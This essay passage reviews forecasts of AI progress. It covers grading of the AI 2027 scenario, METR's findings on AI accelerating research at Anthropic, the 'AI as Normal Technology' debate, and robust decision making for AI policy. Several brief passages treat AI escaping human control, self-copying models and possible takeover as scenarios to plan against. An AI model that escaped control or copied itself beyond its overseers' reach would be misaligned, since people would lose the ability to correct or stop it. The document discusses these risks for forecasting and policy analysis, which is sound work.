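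The scenario's geopolitical predictions have been less accurate. In it, China "wakes up" in mid-2026 and merges its AI projects, but the authors found no sign of this in their August review. The scenario also has OpenBrain well protected against criminal gangs and disloyal staff by then, but the authors judge that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached that standard. Both errors concern what institutions do with a technology, which Wise and Arb Research also found to be forecasters' weakest area.

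In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months take 32, which moves the beginning of the takeoff to about December 2027 and its end to the middle of 2029.

They got that 65 percent by first averaging within categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75 percent, and their median is 84. In August they raised the range to 70–90 percent, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of those scores, SWE-bench, was among the slowest results, so some of the apparent improvement may come from changing the set of predictions.

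Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides a rough baseline for judging the scenario. It analyses a survey that asked people at the start of 2025 about the coming year. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by December, when the actual figure was 81, and underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. The scenario also overestimated SWE-bench, but its revenue forecast was more accurate than theirs.

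*AI 2027* has one company clearly in front, but several have been close together. One reader complained that the authors named no leader when they graded this point, and said that different companies are now ahead at different things. The reader also noted that OpenBrain withholds its best model for months, whereas in early 2026 customers seemed to get the best programming models within weeks. By the autumn, Anthropic had several stronger models that it had not released, so the scenario became more accurate on this detail.

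The authors did nearly all of this grading themselves. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an unaffiliated project, uses AI agents to gather evidence on each prediction, and its maintainer approves every status change. It is still not completely independent, because it uses the authors' grades as one of its reference points.

### Dates that moved out and back

| When | Who | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
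| 2024, as writing began | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| February 2026 | Lifland | Full coding automation | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
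| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount. The November change comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A company has a *Superhuman AI Researcher* roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so the November change is bigger than it looks in the table.

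Bostrom had found that the predicted date of the singularity moved about a year later with each passing year. The dates in these forecasts moved about two years later and then about two years earlier, all within two years. That at least shows that the authors were responding to evidence, but it also shows that any single median deserves little weight.

Since August the authors have stated their dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score. If governments or companies slow AI down in 2027 and no such researcher appears, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

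In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worried that people were treating a possibility as the default. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was more alarmed. He thought AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

The scenario's most important prediction was that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Everything it describes for 2027 depends on this speedup. In February 2026 the authors thought the actual speedup was behind their prediction. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, partly because of a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI.

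In November METR reported on an 11-week investigation of Anthropic that used internal data and about 15 interviews. According to the findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months.

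Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The 1.7 is about 2 to the power 0.8, which assigns AI 80 percent of a doubling. METR's 1.7 for October is ahead of the scenario's 1.9 for December because METR's figure covers all progress, including what comes from buying more computers, while the scenario's covers only software research. If software normally supplies half of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software research to go 2.4 times as fast.

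The lead is sensitive to the inputs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. With 1.4, the same calculation gives an overall speed-up from AI of about 1.3 and a software speed-up of about 1.6, which puts the scenario ahead of reality again.

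Still, the scenario's prediction was more accurate than those of some well-informed people. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. If METR's central estimate is right, the scenario's boldest quantitative prediction was one of its most accurate.

Staff who used the company's best internal model gave much higher estimates, saying on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. However, people are poor judges of this. In METR's earlier experiment, the programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Even if the figure of twelve were accurate, progress might only double, because faster programmers still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

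### Other explanations

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies started training models to reason at length. nostalgebraist noticed that this acceleration came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress accelerated by a similar amount in late 2025, so this may be the same one-off gain from reasoning, arriving later.

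METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. A one-off gain should give Anthropic a faster but constant rate of improvement, while feedback from AI research should make the rate keep rising. One year of noisy scores can't distinguish the two explanations well.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the material was commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument, but it leaves the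 companies in control of the best evidence about their own forecasts, which is a stronger political objection than the suspicion that they are lying.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provides a different kind of evidence. It gives the *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any further training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so it typically gave the correct next piece a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 percent. The loss fell to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models, which raised that probability to 40 percent and then above 45 percent.

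*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one.

This doesn't mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the improvement came from later training, which the loss doesn't measure. He also reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December in *Measuring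 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and likewise stressed that loss does not measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

The kink also doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of human research and unused computing power took effect almost at once. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog, whereas it should keep falling at the same rate or faster if AI is doing more and more of the research. OpenAI's next few models should help show which explanation is correct.

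## Historical reasoning about AI and planning without a fixed endpoint, 2025–2026

Even if AI research is speeding up inside the companies, its effects may take a long time to reach the rest of the world. In April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity had. A month earlier, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) had compared AI models to writing, print and markets in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. Both groups based their expectations on the history of earlier tools and declined to describe an endpoint.

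### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four steps:

1. *Invention.* Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. *Innovation.* Companies turn the method into products, such as a program that drafts contracts.
3. *Adoption.* A person or firm decides to use the product.
4. *Diffusion.* Use spreads through society, and firms, habits and sometimes laws change to make room for it.

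Each step can only go so fast, so a breakthrough in the first may do little to speed up the last. Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from switching to electric power alone. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed people.

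Progress is slower still where mistakes can hurt people. The software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" infections that doctors had already found. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours because losing a game hurts no one. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but they took more than two decades.

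Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having a tool and relying on it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They deny that intelligence is a single scale running from mice through people to machines. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which humans have always increased with tools. By that measure, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, though their brains are much the same. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they expect AI alone to do much better in only a few areas.

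This is a good objection to charts that rank Einstein a little above a chimpanzee. It is less effective against defining superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in almost every field, because anyone can check that field by field without a single scale. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that in chess, a human with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. If many fields turn out like chess, people will have little to add to the computer's work. Analyzing the word "intelligence" cannot settle how many fields are like that, because it is an empirical question.

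Narayanan and Kapoor predict that, unlike in chess, AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology after the essay, that they meant a limit set by chance, not biology. A trained team with good polls and simple software is already close to that limit, they argued, so extra computation could improve its forecasts only slightly. That seems plausible for elections, but less so for designing a chip or a drug, where nobody knows how far the best current design is from the best possible one.

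### Print, prices and card catalogues

Farrell and colleagues start from a different part of history. A baker can learn from the price of wheat that it is scarce without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a war. The price summarises what thousands of people know but leaves out most of the detail. Government statistics and election results do something similar. Farrell and colleagues argue that large AI models summarise an enormous amount of human writing and let people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

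Summaries can mislead the people who depend on them. Before 2008, central banks relied on a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where trouble was building up. AI models are most accurate about situations common in their training data, so heavy use of them might make culture more uniform. Earlier societies developed editors and libel law to deal with print, and deposit insurance to deal with banks. Farrell and colleagues stress that each of these took a long effort by particular people.

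They also say that the effects of such technologies differ markedly from those of steam and electricity. Careful readers of history therefore disagree about whether AI resembles electricity, which is the reference class problem again. An official who has electricity in mind will spend money on training and wait for firms to reorganise, while one who has print in mind will ask who owns the technology. Both responses are sensible, but neither official could use history to justify choosing one policy over the other.

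The paper's riskiest claim is that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and that "scaling", meaning more data and computing power, won't change this. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the point in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They date the singularity to the Industrial Revolution and think nobody can predict how AI will affect society, though scholars can map the effects as they happen.

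By late 2026, companies were running these models as agents that worked for hours or days at a time, alone or in large teams. Farrell and Shalizi could reply that developers achieved this with extra kinds of training, not scale alone, and that a program can finish a long task without goals of its own. Both replies may be right, but anyone who used the card catalogue, one of the 2025 paper's comparisons, to predict what the models could soon do would have guessed far too low.

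### An exception for the disputed case

The *AI 2027* team replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The team disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. It attributes the disagreement mainly to its own expectation that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be able to do most of the things Narayanan and Kapoor say AI can't.

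Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits are external to the AI, since even one that redesigns itself every hour has to wait for patients to respond in a drug trial. But in a footnote to the September 2025 guide, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 this caveat had become part of the thesis. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that the framework is correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity.

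Narayanan and Kapoor are open about this exception, but it sets aside the case in dispute, because *AI 2027* describes such a discontinuity. With that exception, the two sides have much less to disagree about before a discontinuity happens, as both discovered when they tried to write down their differences. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", a system that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and that if anyone deployed such a system within a decade, the world would not be normal at all.

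They also jointly predicted that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. In early 2029, the world would probably look basically as it did in 2025. Humans would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

### Effects on jobs

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor report substantial job losses in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, but say that AI mostly gives professionals modest help rather than replacing them. Call centres would make a good test, because one might expect chatbots to take over answering customers' questions before most other jobs. One possible result would be a 5 percent fall in worldwide call-centre employment over three years, starting in the countries where chatbots spread first.

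That would be about 1.7 percent a year. The fall might speed up later, and a coincidence in timing wouldn't prove that chatbots caused it. But the fall would resemble the electrification of factories much more than the end of work. At least one forecast of sudden change has already failed badly. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Mounk recalls that in 2017 someone now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

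A slow decline in call-centre employment would be much weaker evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view over that of *AI 2027*, whose authors had also accepted that diffusion would be gradual before strong AGI. If the chance of employment falling by less than a tenth in those three years were 90 percent on Narayanan and Kapoor's view and 75 percent on the *AI 2027* view, a fall that small should move an undecided reader to only about 55 to 45 in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor.

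### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published new mathematics from a single unreleased model. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, which settled 90 of the top 500 open problems on one list. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, mostly with one standard prompt, and the model used about three hours' worth of computing per solution. If each group answers roughly one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of the problems it was given.

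The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was still open in October. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the mathematician Terence Tao thought that month that nobody should expect a solution before 2050, and that solving it would take a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

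Tao knew the field as well as anyone and had no stake in an endpoint forecast, yet he was wrong by at least 23 years about something that happened within weeks. Past progress on the problem was a poor guide to future progress once something new was working on it, much as Yudkowsky had argued about causes and trends.

The prediction that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029 also looks bad, but both sides signed it, so neither can use it against the other. People chose the 4,000 problems, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. If independent discovery includes choosing the question, the prediction holds for now. If it means only finding and proving something new once given a question, and mathematics counts as science, the prediction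 failed more than two years early.

In one respect, Narayanan and Kapoor's framework explains the proofs fairly well, because mathematics has almost none of the barriers they describe. A computer can check the answer, a failed attempt harms nobody, and no regulator has to approve the result. Under the framework, AI should move fastest in such fields and slowest in hospitals. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will keep solving the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding.

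AI research also has few of those barriers, which makes it the awkward case. An AI company can use its own tools to improve AI without first persuading cautious customers to adopt them. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This makes the 2025 claim sound too confident, though a doubling is still far from an intelligence explosion.

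The old generalisation that every tool takes something away held up very well. Tao compared the Riemann proof to strip-mining and said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Ihde could have predicted a loss of this sort, but he could not have used the same reasoning to predict the theorem.

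### Did they avoid error or avoid commitment?

The claim that AI's economic effects will take decades is a definite prediction, and so far it has done better than the predictions of executives who expected most work to end within a year or two. The claims about forecasting and persuasion are also definite predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The core of the thesis is much safer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as almost tautological, since its main claim is that AI affects the world when people deploy it and that people can influence how they do so. They also say that disappointment with GPT-5 should not have made anyone more sympathetic to the thesis, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone less so. This is consistent because the thesis is about the later steps, not capabilities, but it also means that a year of spectacular results in mathematics could not count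 against it.

The word "normal" rules out few outcomes. Mounk told Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, objects that Narayanan foresees chief executives being able to hand most of their big decisions to AI systems. If "normal" covers that, it is hard to think of an outcome short of a takeover that the word would exclude.

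Some critics focus on why the thesis that AI is normal technology is popular. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks people like the essay defending it mainly because they would like it to be true. That may be so, but people wanting a forecast to be true is not evidence that it is false.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a principled reason for not forecasting further ahead. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. When the *AI 2027* team pressed them to describe 2035 or 2045, they declined, arguing that such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's assumptions. Declining protects them from the errors of detailed scenarios, but it gives less guidance to a government that must decide something today about 2035.

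### Choosing without agreeing on the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor advise such a government to prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They don't trust anyone's probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no good set of past cases and no precise model to calculate it from. They recommend measures such as early warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI accidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. More had likewise recommended resilient strategies for the highest of his levels of uncertainty.

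*Robust decision making* turns this advice into a procedure. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and water managers have used it to plan for drought on the Colorado River. Ordinary planning starts by asking what will happen and then looks for the best response. Robust decision making starts with a proposed response and looks for the futures in which it would fail:

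1. The planners list their options, what they want to achieve, and the facts they are unsure of.
2. They use a computer model to try each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those facts.
3. They look for what the failures have in common. A reservoir plan might fail only when a long drought coincides with fast population growth.
4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.
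5. They ask how likely the remaining bad conditions would have to be before another option became the better choice.

Here is a tiny version with invented scores from 0 to 100. A government is choosing a policy on powerful AI models.

| Option | AI changes things gradually | Many people lose jobs quickly | AI escapes human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| License a few companies | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Let anyone publish models | 90 | 50 | 0 |
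| Build defences, monitor, and restrict later if necessary | 80 | 60 | 45 |

One way to compare the options is by *regret*, the difference between an option's score and the best score available in the same future. Across the three futures, licensing has regrets of 40, 20 and 0, open publication has 0, 10 and 60, and the third option has 10, 0 and 15. The third option is the most robust choice because its worst regret is 15, compared with 40 for licensing and 60 for open publication. It scores best in only one of the three futures.

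The government still needs some probabilities, but they can be rough. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of quick job losses is 20 percent. Open publication has a higher average score than the third option only if the chance of losing control is below about 11 percent, so two advisers who put that chance at 15 and 60 percent would both still prefer the third option to open publication.

Forecasts are needed again when a step can't be undone. The score of 45 in the bottom row depends on the government seeing a warning in time to act. If the warning comes too late, the score might be 5, which would raise the worst regret from 15 to 55 and make licensing the most robust choice. So the answer depends on a forecast of how quickly AI could go from harmless to uncontrollable, which was the two sides' original disagreement.

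Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is also irreversible, because anyone can keep a copy and officials can't recall every copy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models for now but acknowledge that such models might make a superintelligence harder to control. They want officials to be ready to change course, but officials could then stop only new releases.

The table also leaves out every future that nobody thought of. A computer can test a plan against ten thousand droughts, but not against an earthquake unless somebody has put earthquakes in the model. Kauffman's objection to listing possibilities applies to the table as much as to a single forecast.

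### Aiming for a place with many exits

Robust decision making helps people choose between policies, but it takes their aims as given. The philosopher William MacAskill asks what to aim for when people don't yet know what the best future would be. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares society to molten glass, which people can still blow into many shapes but which may one day harden. A government that used advanced AI to enforce its values permanently would prevent society from changing course, even if its values were better than most.

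MacAskill therefore wants people to aim for a state from which many good futures stay reachable, which he calls *viatopia* in later essays. Unlike a utopia, it is an intermediate stage where people can consider where to go next. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, people with different moral views could all flourish, and societies would make their largest decisions slowly and after real debate. Carrico would probably have liked the room for different moral views.

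Keeping different futures reachable doesn't require predicting one endpoint, but it still takes a good deal of prediction, because people have to know which choices would close futures off. Extinction obviously would. It is less clear whether a later parliament could repeal a law letting AI systems own property, or whether the new owners could block repeal permanently.

MacAskill recognises a further problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox. To stop any one group from fixing the future, a society may have to lock in some rules of its own, such as protections for free speech and free movement and limits on power. Those rules also prevent some futures, including any good ones that would have needed different rules. He thinks the trade-off is worthwhile, and it probably is, but accepting it means judging which futures are worth keeping.

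Waiting can also do harm. Suppose a new technology has a 70 percent chance of being worth 100 and a 30 percent chance of being worth minus 200, and nobody could undo its introduction. Going ahead now is worth 10 on average. Waiting ten years loses 20, perhaps because people die of diseases the technology would have cured. If people learn during those years which kind of technology it is, they can use it only when it's good, so waiting is worth 50 on average. If they learn nothing and go ahead anyway, waiting is worth minus 10. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of learning is more than one in three, so deciding whether to wait requires a forecast of that chance.

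*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the same authors as *AI 2027*, also moves towards keeping options open. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which researchers work on alignment, power stays widely spread and the process remains reversible. Like *AI 2027*, the plan has an endpoint with a date, but it treats the date as something people could choose.

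### Opening the floodgates

Pickering, who had argued in 2008 that nobody can list what humans might become, prefers experiment to planning. *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene* (Pickering, 2025) begins with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who thought that nature consists of tangled feedback loops. People can often get the effect they want from such a system, but they usually get others as well, as when DDT killed songbirds along with insects. Pickering thinks people should act *with* such systems, by trying something, watching what happens and adjusting, instead of imposing a design.

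His main example is the Glen Canyon Dam, which engineers completed in 1963 on the Colorado River, upstream of the Grand Canyon. The dam stored water and generated electricity as intended, but it also trapped the sediment that used to rebuild the sandbanks downstream. The banks eroded, native fish and plants declined, and alien species moved in.

In 1983 the operators had to release a great deal of water in an emergency, and the flood happened to rebuild some of the sandbanks. The sandbanks wore away again, but the accident gave people the idea of staging floods deliberately. Under a programme of "adaptive management", the operators began to do this, measuring the effects of each flood and altering the next. Each flood helped for a while. The operators then tried opening the gates when heavy rain had filled two tributaries, the Paria and the Little Colorado, with extra sediment. This worked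 better and became part of the rules for running the dam.

Pickering calls the programme a success, though he relies partly on the account of the government agency that runs the dam, and he says the damage returns between floods. It is still a good example of people solving a problem that nobody could have solved by analysis alone, and they didn't need to know what the river would look like in 2100 to do it.

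They still needed forecasts. An operator who waits for sediment from the Paria has to estimate how much has arrived and how far a flood will carry it, so the programme's scientists build models to help. Pickering, a former physicist, regards such models as revisable guides to "seeing in the dark", and he quotes the cybernetician Stafford Beer's view that plans should be "continuously aborting". Discarding a model when it fails is excellent practice, but people can only tell that it has failed if it predicted something.

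The experiments also give quick results, because the river responds within days or weeks. The operators can close the gates, and because the sandbanks wear away anyway, a badly timed flood does limited harm and they can try again another year. A company testing a new AI model on a closed network would have many of these advantages, but not if the model had copied itself onto computers around the world or the company had published its weights.

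Pickering also admires the Aboriginal Australian practice of lighting frequent small fires, which kept fuel from building up for a large one. This example has less margin for error, and people who light such fires have to predict the wind. In April 2022 the United States Forest Service lost control of a deliberate burn in New Mexico, and it became part of the largest wildfire in the state's recorded history. The foresters learned from the fire, as Pickering would want them to, but only after several hundred families had lost their homes.

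The 1983 flood could have ended the same way. The water that rebuilt the sandbanks also tore deep holes in the dam's spillway tunnels, and the operators held back the rising lake partly by putting sheets of plywood on top of the gates. If the dam had failed, nobody could have adjusted the next flood.
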